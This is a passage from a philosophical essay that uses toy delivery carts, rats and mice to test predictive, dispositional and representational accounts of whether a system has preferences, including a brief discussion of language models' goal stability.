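Suppose U is the delivery score, which is 2 for route A, 4 for B and 3 for C, and a cart always takes B from the full menu. As β grows, the predicted probability of B approaches 1, and its logarithm approaches 0. A uniform guess gives B a probability of 1/3, so MEG is 0 − log(1/3) = log 3, or about 1.10 nats. If the cart chooses at random, no model policy does better than the uniform guess, so MEG is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that these are the bounds for a single decision, with MEG equal to 0 for uniform choice and to the logarithm of the number of options for a uniquely best policy. In their example,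 a mouse that can go left or right has an MEG of log 2, or 0.69, if it always goes towards the cheese, and 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time.

| What the cart does with all three routes | Best β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes B | Infinite | 1.10 |
| Takes B 80% of the time, A and C 10% each | 1.34 | 0.41 |
| Takes each route a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes C | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes A | Minus infinite | 1.10 |

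The last two rows may be surprising. A cart that always takes the worst route scores as high as one that always takes the best, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who would rather call such a cart negatively goal-directed. A cart that always takes C is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because C's utility equals the average of the three, so taking it is no evidence that the delivery score matters either way.

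When the utility function is unknown, the measure takes the highest MEG over a class of functions. The cart that always takes C would score 1.10 if the class included a function that puts C first. If any function of the system's own actions is allowed, every system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. Researchers have to choose other variables, such as whether the parcels arrive.

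The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff by enlarging the target area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The best policy's MEG for reaching the target fell as the task became easier, because more policies would have succeeded anyway. MEG over a class of utility functions stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares.

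### Whether the scores describe the system

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that measures like these show how well a modelling framework fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. Its examples are variations on the mouse.

In one example, there is no cheese, so nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets any. Its MEG is therefore 0 whether it searches hard or wanders about. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure does not distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. The carts would also have an MEG of 0 at a depot where all the routes had equal scores.

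Another objection is that behaviour may not settle how finely to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The same problem arises for the carts, even with three routes. A cart that wanted to carry as close to seven parcels as possible would also rank the routes B, C, A, so the choices we have seen don't distinguish it from a cart that wants a high delivery score.

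Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that smell the same cheese and move at the same time. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, and the causal diagrams that MEG uses do not allow such loops. Game theory offers workarounds, but the researcher has to assume that the mice are either competing or cooperating, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

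A defender of Dennett's view can accept most of this but deny that it makes preferences subjective. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett insists that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". Once we fix the menu, the utility function and the policy, nobody can reasonably dispute that the score is 1.10.

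The missing cheese is then the easiest case to answer. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. We can test the mouse again in a grid that has cheese. The case with two mice shows that MEG is hard to compute when agents interact, but Rajcic and Søgaard grant that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

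Dennett makes a concession on the harder problem of how to describe the goal. In *Real Patterns*, two people interpret the same woman, Ella, differently. Each predicts her well over the long run and treats the failures as noise, yet they sometimes disagree about what she will do next. Dennett thinks both patterns can be real, and that there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs and desires is hers. If so, there may also be no fact about whether a cart prefers high delivery scores or loads of about seven parcels, unless some further choice favours one description. People who think of a preference as something definite inside the chooser will find this hard to accept.

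The practical disagreement is smaller than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests. They ask researchers to state their modelling assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings, but they do not think the measures are misguided. Orseau and colleagues' result on changing goals is a good argument for these precautions.

### Whether the table cart has preferences

Every score so far is the same for the table cart and the scoring cart, because they make the same choices. But anyone who has the table cart's list already knows what the cart will do, so ascribing a preference for B to it adds no information, just as ascribing desires to the lectern added none.

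Someone without the list, however, who has seen the cart take B from {B, C} and C from {A, C} can predict what it will take from the other two menus by assuming it has a ranking. Without that assumption, all six combinations of choices would remain possible. Ascribing a ranking therefore helps predict the cart's behaviour, but only a little.

With ten routes, the list has to cover 1,013 menus with more than one route, and a ranking replaces its roughly 2,290 bits with 22. Giving the list a short name such as "list T" doesn't help because, as Dennett points out, a system of names has to be able to name every possible case, and at worst the names are then as long as the descriptions they replace. Dennett also doesn't require the ranking to be written down anywhere in the cart. Birds' wings, similarly, conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

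By this standard, the table cart with ten routes has preferences and the one with three barely does, although they work in the same way. Dennett can call this a difference of degree, like that between thermostats. But a simple explanation for the table cart's pattern is that its maker compared the scores and wrote down the winners. Arguably, the preferences were the maker's and the cart only carries a record of them.

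Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a stricter condition that might exclude the table cart. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food unites them in a way that a mechanical account can't. The table cart fails this condition because "it looks up the menu and takes the route beside it" covers everything it does. The scoring cart seems to fail too, since "it computes the scores and takes the highest" is just as complete. The trained cart has the best chance of passing because nobody has a short account of how its network chooses, but finding one could remove that advantage.

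## The view that preferring is a disposition that adapts when circumstances change

Predictive scores depend on what a system actually does, so a cart that always takes route B gets the same score whether or not it would avoid B in a flood. On a dispositional view, whether the cart has preferences depends partly on what it would do in a flood.

Robert Stalnaker's well-known version of this view, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines desire and belief together. He holds that to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. To believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Applied to preference, this means someone prefers X to Y if they are disposed to pursue X when they think they can't have both. Tony, who avoids Pizza Vesuvio only because he thinks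 it is closed, can still prefer it on this account, because he would go there if he learned it was open.

The definitions refer to each other because no fixed list of behaviours goes with a desire. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, illustrates this with someone who wants an ice cream cone. They will normally take one if you offer it, but not if they think it is a tube of axle grease, or if they want even more to avoid owing you a favour.

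The dispositional view still faces a counterexample when it takes beliefs into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire describes Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault. The thought makes him nervous, so he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this result by treating a desire as a state whose function is to produce action. The player's belief may sometimes cause double faults, but that isn't its function.

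For functionalists, a preference is whatever inner state works with beliefs to produce the right actions. Gilbert Ryle held an older view, that a disposition does not cause anything. For Ryle, calling a glass brittle only means that it breaks easily. Ryle and the functionalists would run the same tests on a cart, but they can disagree about two carts that behave alike in every possible circumstance.

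### The flooded route

Suppose rain floods part of route B, so it takes 5 minutes instead of 2. Its score falls from 4 to 8 − 2 × 5 = −2. Routes A and C still score 2 and 3.

| Menu | Best route during the flood | Scoring cart, once informed | Table cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A | A | B |
| {A, C} | C | C | C |
| {B, C} | C | C | B |
| {A, B, C} | C | C | B |

The scoring cart also takes B until someone enters the new time in its map, and then it switches to C. Taking B in the meantime doesn't count against it on Stalnaker's definition, because B would be the best route if the map were right. The table cart stores no travel times, so it goes on taking B unless its maker rewrites the list, and in that case the maker has done the adapting.

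Nobody could have found this difference by watching the carts on dry days, even if they had seen every choice from every menu. The carts differ in counterfactual robustness, the degree to which their behaviour would still serve the same objective if circumstances were different.

It is hard to rule out that the table cart prefers B itself rather than a high score, but its behavior provides very little evidence for this. If the entrance to B moved, the cart would not look for it. The cart is disposed to produce one output, much as the woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter.

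The trained cart is harder to test because its only input is a menu, which can't include news of the flood. Suppose its maker had also given it current travel times during and after training. If B took 2 minutes on every training run, the cart had no chance to learn how changes in B's time affect reward, and it may well drive into the flood. If the times varied, it may have learned to weigh minutes against parcels.

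The cart may also have learned a cruder rule, such as avoiding B when B takes more than four minutes. That cart would pass the test with a 5-minute flood. But if B took 3 minutes, it would choose B and score 2, when C would score 3. A single flood is therefore weak evidence. A better test would try many values for B's time, especially near two and a half minutes, where the best choice changes.

### Rats and devalued food

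Psychologists have a similar test for animals, called outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the other food. The food from the lever was sucrose pellets, and the experimenters created the aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which made the rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

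The rats then got access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control group. Since no pellets arrived during this test, the rats could not have learned from it that pressing led to something nasty. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced pellets and that pellets were now bad. If the sight of the lever had triggered pressing by itself, both groups should have pressed equally. Later tests found that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a difference in strength doesn't explain the result.

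The flood and the devaluing injection both test whether an action depends on its expected result. The flood changes what the action leads to, whereas the injection changes how good the result is for the rat. In the scoring cart, the flood would be a change to the map and the injection a change to the formula.

Rats may lose this sensitivity with long practice. In several experiments, rats that had trained for much longer responded less to devaluation, which psychologists take as a sign of habit. However, *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that other animal experiments have not always found this. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed the alcohol lever less when they had just had access to alcohol, even after at least 100 training sessions.

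The evidence for people is weaker still. An early study found that overtraining made people more habitual, but several later attempts to repeat it failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that some apparent habits resulted from poor devaluation procedures. Three experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* were closer to the flood example, because they changed what the action led to. At first, pressing a key made a reward more likely, and then the experimenters reversed this. People with three days of extra training cut back on pressing just as much as people with less.

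If an overtrained rat keeps pressing for food it now dislikes, it may still have preferences about food, since it may refuse the pellets when they arrive. On the dispositional view, the natural conclusion is that the pressing no longer depends on those preferences. In *Stimulus control of habits*, devaluation did not reduce rats' pressing while no food was arriving, but they pressed less once the devalued food came. The table cart would not change its behavior even then.

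It can also be hard to know when an animal has the relevant information. In some experiments, thirsty rats that became ill after drinking sucrose solution pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the solution again since the illness. Other experimenters found that rats pressed less even without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by training rats to perform two actions in sequence. After the illness, the rats performed the action closer to the reward less often whether or not they had tasted the sucrose again, but they performed the earlier action less often only if they had. An experimenter who left out the second taste could easily have mistaken the earlier action for a habit.

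### Finding agents by experiment

Zachary Kenton and colleagues turned this kind of test into a definition in *Discovering agents*. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe also produces an optimal result, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

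Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice, so it goes where it intends with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

The mouse has a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese if it tries to go left and a 0.7 chance if it tries to go right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will try to go left. The same happens if the cheese is placed as before but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time.

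Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal graph in which the mouse's decision affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. They add a "mechanism" for each variable, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the decision is the mouse's decision rule, the one for the position is the chance of slipping, and the one for getting the cheese is the cheese's likely location. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the decision rule changes.

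Cutting links in the graph shows what the mouse is trying to get. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its decision no longer affects its position, it stops responding to where the cheese is, which suggests that it had been responding because of the effects its decision would have.

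We can do the same with the carts. When B's travel time changes, the scoring cart changes its choices from the menus, and the table cart doesn't. The scoring cart avoided delays only because they lowered the score, so if an engineer then sets the charge per minute to zero, it takes A and ignores floods.

The method works well even with only three routes, unlike a test based on compression. But the proof that it recovers the correct graph assumes that agents choose optimally after every change and never switch without a reason, so a slow learner could fail the test while still pursuing something.

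A change in behaviour must also serve the objective. A faulty cart that switched to A whenever it rained would be responding to circumstances without serving the delivery score. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts a version of the definition, therefore requires that the adaptation maintain or improve performance on the objective.

### Whether a maker's adaptation counts

Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will carry on as before, so by itself it isn't an agent under this definition. But its designers would probably have designed a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They likewise conclude that a policy trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent, but that the training process is,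 because it would produce a different policy in a different environment.

By this reasoning, the table cart and its maker together form an agent. This helps us predict what next year's table cart will do, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether this cart prefers B. A plumber who plugs a pipe with a rock would have chosen a larger rock for a wider pipe, yet few people would say that the rock prefers dry floors. If we count the maker's adaptation as the object's own, almost any well-designed object will have preferences.

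On this view, a system can have a preference that originated outside it. Block makes a similar point about intelligence, which can be our own even if it resulted mainly from our parents' efforts. The maker wrote the scoring cart's formula, but the cart can now respond to a flood without the maker's help.

A finished policy that receives travel times is a less clear case. Its mapping from menus and times to routes is fixed, but if we ignore the times and look only at which route it takes from each menu, its choices change during a flood. The same is true of the scoring cart, whose formula stays the same when someone updates its map. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether something counts as a decision depends on which variables the researcher includes.

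*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes more broadly that whether a system is adaptive or has a goal depends on where we draw its boundary and which changes we count, and that some of these choices are arbitrary. For the carts, though, we make many of these choices when we pose the question. If we ask whether this cart, without its maker, will avoid a slow route once it has the travel times, the answer does not depend on who is asking.

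### A table with flood entries

The maker of the table cart could make it pass the flood test by adding lines to the table. If each of the three routes can be dry or flooded, there are eight combinations, with seven menus for each, so 56 lines are enough. Given the menu and the state of the roads, the new cart would switch from B to C just as the scoring cart does.

Block uses a much larger table to argue that no behavioural capacity is enough for intelligence. In his example, programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. A machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with what the two parties have typed so far, then prints the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

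Block thinks a lookup table could, in principle, produce all behaviour. The senses can pass on only a finite number of distinguishable signals in a lifetime, so a large enough table could list a response to every sequence of them. His argument also doesn't depend on people having written the replies. He thinks the machine would be no more intelligent if the table had come about by cosmic accident, because it would still only be looking things up.

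Block's argument is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, so someone could agree with him about the conversation machine and still hold that preferring requires less. But his argument applies to the claim that a preference is only a disposition to adapt. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and a table that lists a policy for each intervention meets that definition.

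The easiest reply is to test more conditions. A cart with a 56-line table will fail if a route becomes slow without flooding, or if the number of parcels changes. More tests would catch any table that someone is likely to build, but not Block's, because the programmers can always add entries for the new conditions. A defender also can't require success in every circumstance for ever, since people would fail that test too.

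Another reply is that the table would be too large. If each route can take any of 60 travel times, three routes require about 1.5 million lines and ten require about 6 × 10²⁰. A table for conversation would be far larger. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that the number of entries in Block's table would have about 17,500 digits. The volume of the observable universe in cubic Planck lengths, units far smaller than an atom, has only 186 digits. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) also rejects lookup tables as an explanation of how realistic agents act in complex environments.

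Block answers that the lookup-table machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. They could require that the system not need an explosively large search, but that concerns what happens inside the machine, so they would be giving up the view that behaviour alone decides whether a system is intelligent. I think Block is right about the definition, but the size of the table still matters when we treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence.

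 If a real system adapts well to a wide range of conditions, it almost certainly isn't using a complete table.

McDermott objects that the table may not be so different from an intelligent program. Programmers often speed up software by storing answers in advance. Suppose the scoring cart stores each answer as it computes it, until it has one for every menu and every combination of travel times. It then never uses its formula, and an engineer deletes the formula. The result is a table cart with complete flood entries. If the scoring cart had preferences, it is hard to say when it lost them. McDermott concludes that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program.

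The scoring cart and the table still differ in causal structure. The scoring cart has one stored number for B's travel time, which affects its choice from every menu that contains B, and another for the charge per minute, which affects nearly every choice. An engineer can change either number separately, but making the same change in the table would mean rewriting a huge number of unconnected lines. A functionalist can therefore say that the scoring cart has one state that works like a belief about B and another that works like a preference, whereas the table has neither. On this view, deleting the formula removed the preference, even though the cart's behaviour stayed the same.

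Choices alone cannot establish this difference. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that a system that adapts well enough to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The proof reconstructs that model from the system's policy. We can do something similar with a cart by slowing B down until the cart switches to C. If B has one more parcel, the switch happens at 3 minutes instead of 2.5, so a parcel makes up for half a minute. But a complete table would give the same results, because its choices contain the exchange rate between parcels and minutes even though no single part of the table stores it.

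### Language models and stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether large language models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They answer the worry that producing text is too limited to count as acting by pointing out that a person whose whole life consisted of typing could still want things. Some models also control robots, and others play games against opponents. In one study, ChatGPT-3 offered more money in a bargaining game if it had earlier received an offer itself.

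Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. This resembles the scoring cart's response to the flood, except that the agent often has to discover the problem itself.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, are more confident about language agents, which combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. In their example, an agent in a simulated town had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used the answers in its plans. They take this as a clear sign that the agent was disposed to bring about a successful party. The example shows the agent adjusting its means to new information, but we can't tell from one party how stable the goal was.

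Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about stability. A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They also note that users set the goals of coding agents, that the agents they discuss start each session without memories of earlier ones, and that training may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of desires. The origin of the goals seems the least serious of these problems, since the scoring cart can keep pursuing its maker's objective during a flood.

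One defence of the idea that models have desires is that each session creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This is plausible when the tasks differ that much. But if every change of wording creates a new agent, no instability could count against the claim. Another defence is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it differently in each session. This defence would need a prediction about which changes of wording should alter the model's behaviour and which shouldn't.

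Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence as inconclusive and suggest testing how a model's strategy in a game changes with the prompt. Such a test would complement the flood case. A cart that prefers high scores should change its route when B becomes slow, but not because someone printed the menu in a different font.

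## The view that preferring requires the system to represent and compare value

Anyone who thinks the scoring cart lost its preferences when an engineer replaced its formula with a complete table has to explain what the formula contributed. One answer is that the formula let the cart represent how good each route was and compare routes on that basis. Hausman and the philosopher David Spurrett both give accounts of this kind. Hausman's is about people, while Spurrett wants an account that could apply to an insect.

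### Total subjective comparative evaluations

Hausman holds that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. "Evaluation" here means only a ranking that influences choice. These evaluations are comparative because they rank options against each other. They are subjective because they rank options as the agent understands them, so they can change when the agent's beliefs change. They are total because they include everything that influences the agent's choice apart from beliefs and constraints.

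Hausman bases this on how choices are explained by economists, who assume that people choose the option they most prefer among those they know are available. That assumption would be false if something outside a person's preference ranking, such as a moral commitment, also affected the choice. Economists also explain a vote partly by the voter's preference about who wins, although she can't choose the winner.

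The scoring cart's scores fit most of this description. They rank the routes, and the ranking determines the choice. They depend on the travel times in the cart's map, so an outdated map can give route B a score of 2.5 instead of 4. They are total evaluations, because only parcels and minutes count for or against a route. In the ambulance cart, which leaves the quickest route free for ambulances, the same score would be a partial evaluation, unless we treat the ambulance rule as a constraint on which routes are available.

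Hausman says that a total ranking can rest on a whim, and that calling it an evaluation implies nothing about its source. He was replying to Angner, who had read him as claiming that people arrive at their preferences by exhaustive weighing. If Hausman is right, the cart's ranking can be an evaluation even though the cart doesn't deliberate and its maker decided how many parcels one minute is worth.

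It is still doubtful whether the cart meets the "subjective" condition, because it may lack the mental capacities that a mentalist view requires. But Hausman accepts Guala's argument about committees, animals and robots, and therefore limits the account to human preferences, which leaves open whether the cart has preferences of another kind.

### Preferences simple enough for insects

In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) identifies an animal's preferences with its representations of the expected value of each action. These help it choose among the many possible uses of its one body. Going to the waterhole, for example, provides water but uses energy and may bring the animal close to a predator, while staying to eat has other benefits and drawbacks. An animal that represents the expected value of each action can compare them and choose a better one more often. These representations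 are sub-personal, meaning they belong to processes within the animal, and the animal doesn't have to be aware of them or reason with them.

The values have to be more abstract than calories or litres of water, because what an animal most needs changes from hour to hour. Spurrett cites experiments in which monkeys chose between targets by looking at them and received juice or water as a reward. Before each eye movement, activity in the brain circuits that control eye movements varied with the expected reward for each target. In a later experiment, the activity of neurons of this kind also varied with the value of social rewards.

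Some effective control systems work without preferences in this sense. A sensor sets off a car's airbag in a crash, but its signal doesn't encode a value and nothing compares it with other signals. Sea slugs release a hormone during egg-laying that suppresses feeding, which stops them from eating their own eggs. The slug doesn't represent eating its eggs as a bad option.

Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who studied rats choosing between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, wrote that orderly choice *requires* the animal to represent all the competing rewards on one scale. Taken literally, this claim is contradicted by the table cart, which chooses in a perfectly orderly way without representing anything on a scale. Spurrett claims only that representing value is one good solution, and that evolution will favour it when the benefits outweigh the disadvantages.

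### Drives and preferences

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that most animals need preferences. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) sets out his argument and replies to it. Sterelny thinks that animals developed something like beliefs because the outside world is hard to interpret, partly because predators, prey and parasites deceive each other. The parts of a body have little reason to deceive each other, so evolution should make internal signals such as thirst clear and reliable. An animal could then rely on drives, which signal that some bodily condition has moved away from its proper level, and on a built-in ranking to settle conflicts between them.

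Sterelny reserves "preference" for motivation that represents goals in the outside world and lets an animal plan how to reach them. Such preferences are useful because an animal can learn them and they can cover needs its ancestors never had. But Sterelny is confident only that humans and their close extinct relatives have had them, and doubts that even human preferences, as we ordinarily describe them, correspond closely to states in the brain.

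Spurrett's first reply is that the state of the body is also hard to detect. Artificial sweeteners, for example, set off receptors for sugar. To work out whether it is too cold, an animal has to combine signals from receptors that are spread very unevenly, with about eight cold receptors for every warm one on the nose and about four for every warm one on the cheeks. His second reply is that even a perfect signal of thirst would not determine what an animal should do, because it could drink or eat something that contains water, and each option has its own risks.

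A fixed ranking of drives also prevents trade-offs. Suppose a cart always takes the quickest route and considers parcels only to break ties. It takes route C, which scores 3, over route B, which scores 4, and it would still take C if B carried a thousand parcels. This is good enough for some jobs, and Spurrett agrees that simple hierarchies often work well.

The disagreement is partly about words. Spurrett grants that if drives represent how strong a need is, they do roughly what Spurrett's preferences do. Spurrett also thinks Sterelny chose the wrong target, because the core of our ordinary idea of desire is that people want some things more than others, and planning is a further ability. Spurrett seems right about preference, since someone can prefer tea to coffee without planning anything. Still, there may be a real division between drives and desires. *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017)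 uses experiments on incentive learning to argue for one. In incentive learning, animals learn how much a food or drink is worth to them in their current state, often by tasting it again.

### What the number 4 means

The scoring cart computes a 4 for route B. Spurrett would count this as a preference only if the 4 represents B's value, which isn't obvious. The 4 might mean that B is good, or it might be an instruction to take B. It might also be just the result of subtracting twice two minutes from eight parcels.

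Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, uses a grocery list to explain the difference between describing and instructing. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the list when it is an inventory, and in the contents of the bag when it is a shopping list. Millikan calls the inventory descriptive and the shopping list directive, though the same words can serve as either, depending on how someone uses the list.

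Butlin (2021) points out in *Directive Content* that we don't know what makes a state that affects action an instruction to do something rather than a description of that action as having a certain value. In the scoring cart, though, B's score can't be the instruction "take B", because if the depot adds route D, which scores 5, B still scores 4 but the cart takes D. Any instruction must come after the cart has compared the scores.

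B's score of 4 doesn't mean "B is good" either. When B floods, its score drops to −2, but the cart still takes it just as readily if it is the only route available. Adding 100 to every score would not change any choice. The cart does not distinguish good routes from bad ones, so the 4 can mean at most that B is better than a route that scores 3. This is enough for a preference, which only requires a comparison.

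We still need a reason to say "better" instead of "higher-numbered". Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, discusses what it takes for an experience to feel good or bad, and considers two conditions that a state might have to meet to evaluate something:

- The input condition is that the state tracks how good or bad the thing is. It has to do this by tracking some descriptive property.
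- The output condition is that the state motivates actions that imply a stance towards the thing, such as approaching or avoiding it.

Butlin contrasts this with someone who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning. Turning left doesn't imply that the junction is good or bad. Similarly, the table cart takes B in response to a menu without having any state that rates B.

The scoring cart meets the output condition in a simple way, because raising a route's score can make the cart take it and never makes the cart drop it. The input condition is harder to assess. A score built from parcels and minutes can still track value, since any state that tracks value has to track something of this sort. But we have to accept the depot's standard of a good route before we can say that the score tracks goodness.

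A sceptic could reply that the arithmetic and the rule "take the highest" already explain everything the cart does. But the score could keep its role if the arithmetic changed. If the maker also subtracted points for battery use, the score would no longer be parcels minus twice the minutes, though the rest of the cart would use it exactly as before. The formula is only how the cart computes the 4, which it then uses to rank B. In this limited sense the 4 is an evaluation, but it doesn't imply that B is better *for the cart*.

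Butlin also suggests, tentatively, that states that feel good or bad feed into further thinking rather than causing actions directly. AlphaGo's value network, which rates possible future positions, might qualify because its ratings influence which move the program chooses. Butlin is more doubtful about deep Q-networks, which output a value for each available action, because these values come at the end of the evaluation and are more like feelings of motivation. The cart's scores resemble those of a deep Q-network. That may be a reason to doubt that the cart feels anything about route B, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the cart prefers B, because being more motivated to take B than C is close to what we ordinarily mean by preferring B.

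The formula may be closer to a goal than any single score. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that a state represents an instruction only if it helps bring about an outcome without being tied to one behaviour. By this standard, a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger. B's score can affect only whether the cart takes B, but the formula leads the cart to B on a dry day and to C in a flood, and both choices serve the same outcome.

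### Objectives that only the designer uses

A programmer can label part of a program "goal" without giving the program a goal. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes this point about symbols in traditional AI programs. Merely declaring that a symbol stands for something makes it represent that thing for us, not for the system. To represent it for the system, the symbol must have the right causal function in the system.

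An objective is explicit in a system if part of the system represents it and the system's choices depend on that part. It is implicit if the choices serve the objective but nothing in the system represents it. The delivery score is explicit in the scoring cart. It is implicit in the table cart, because only the maker used the score. Reproduction is an implicit objective for a sea slug that doesn't eat its eggs. Spurrett allows for implicit objectives in animals generally, since an animal can represent the value of its actions without representing the overall goal those values serve.

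A system can represent values without representing the formula behind them. Suppose a cart stores only the numbers 2, 4 and 3 for routes A, B and C, and takes the available route with the highest number. This cart compares values, but it can't work out new ones. Spurrett considers a similar system, which evolution has tuned to rank its actions but which can't learn, and regards it as close enough to having preferences.

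*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a system evaluates things for itself only if its valuations are grounded in its own persistence. Most current AI systems fail because designers, reward models and human preference data supply their valuations. The scoring cart also fails, even though it represents and uses the objective. The standard therefore concerns what the system has at stake, which is separate from whether it represents value.

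Training could have given the cart an explicit or an implicit delivery score. Researchers look for representations of value in real networks. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), for example, discusses a simple statistical model that predicted language models' reported judgements from their internal activity. But being able to read a value from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Numbers that the cart never reads

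Suppose the table cart's maker adds a column with each route's score, but the cart never reads that column. The cart then contains accurate information about the value of every route, but the information does not affect its choices. An engineer could change B's score from 4 to 400 or −400 and the cart would still make the same choices.

Representationalists can exclude this case by requiring the system to use the representation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes such a condition, which Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs in language models. The representation must help determine the model's output, and the test is whether altering it systematically changes behaviour. The unread column fails this test. Dispositionalists agree that the column isn't a preference, because it makes no difference to what the cart is disposed to do.

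The two views disagree about other carts.

| Cart | Contains values for routes | Uses them to choose | Avoids B once informed of the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table cart | No | No | No |
| Table cart with an unread column | Yes | No | No |
| Stored-score cart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Table cart with complete flood entries | No | No | Yes |
| Scoring cart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A representationalist can say that the stored-score cart prefers B even as it drives into the flood, because it compares routes by value, though its value for B is out of date. A dispositionalist will reply that a cart that can't respond to bad news about B has only a fixed habit of taking B. The cart with flood entries gets the opposite verdicts, because it responds to every flood but never compares anything.

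A mixed design is harder for both sides. A cart might use a table for familiar menus and compute scores only when a menu includes a new route. It can evaluate B and C, but it takes B from the familiar menu {B, C} without doing so. The representationalist can say that the cart has a preference but isn't acting on it, like the overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer likes. The dispositionalist can say that the cart's preference covers only some menus. Here the representationalist's description is more informative, because an engineer can learn from it that clearing the table would restore the cart's ability to avoid floods.

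### Value spread through a network

If preferring required values to be stored as numbers in one place, many animals might not have preferences. Spurrett doubts that brains have a single central store of values. It is more likely that different processes evaluate options separately, some with their own rough copies of the animal's values, and that urgent responses such as fleeing sometimes bypass comparison. The copies can conflict, as when someone who has given up a drug still finds their attention drawn to things they associate with it.

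A representationalist should therefore accept a pattern of activity across many parts of a network as a representation of value. But this makes the view harder to distinguish from the dispositional one. Whenever a network chooses B over C, some overall state of the network leads to that choice, and we could call that state its higher valuation of B. By the same reasoning, even a complete table would represent value across all its lines.

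One way to prevent this is to ask whether a single change to the pattern alters many choices coherently, as changing the penalty per minute does in the scoring cart. If strengthening one pattern in the trained cart made every slow route less attractive, that would be good evidence that the network represents a penalty for time, even if thousands of connections contribute to it.

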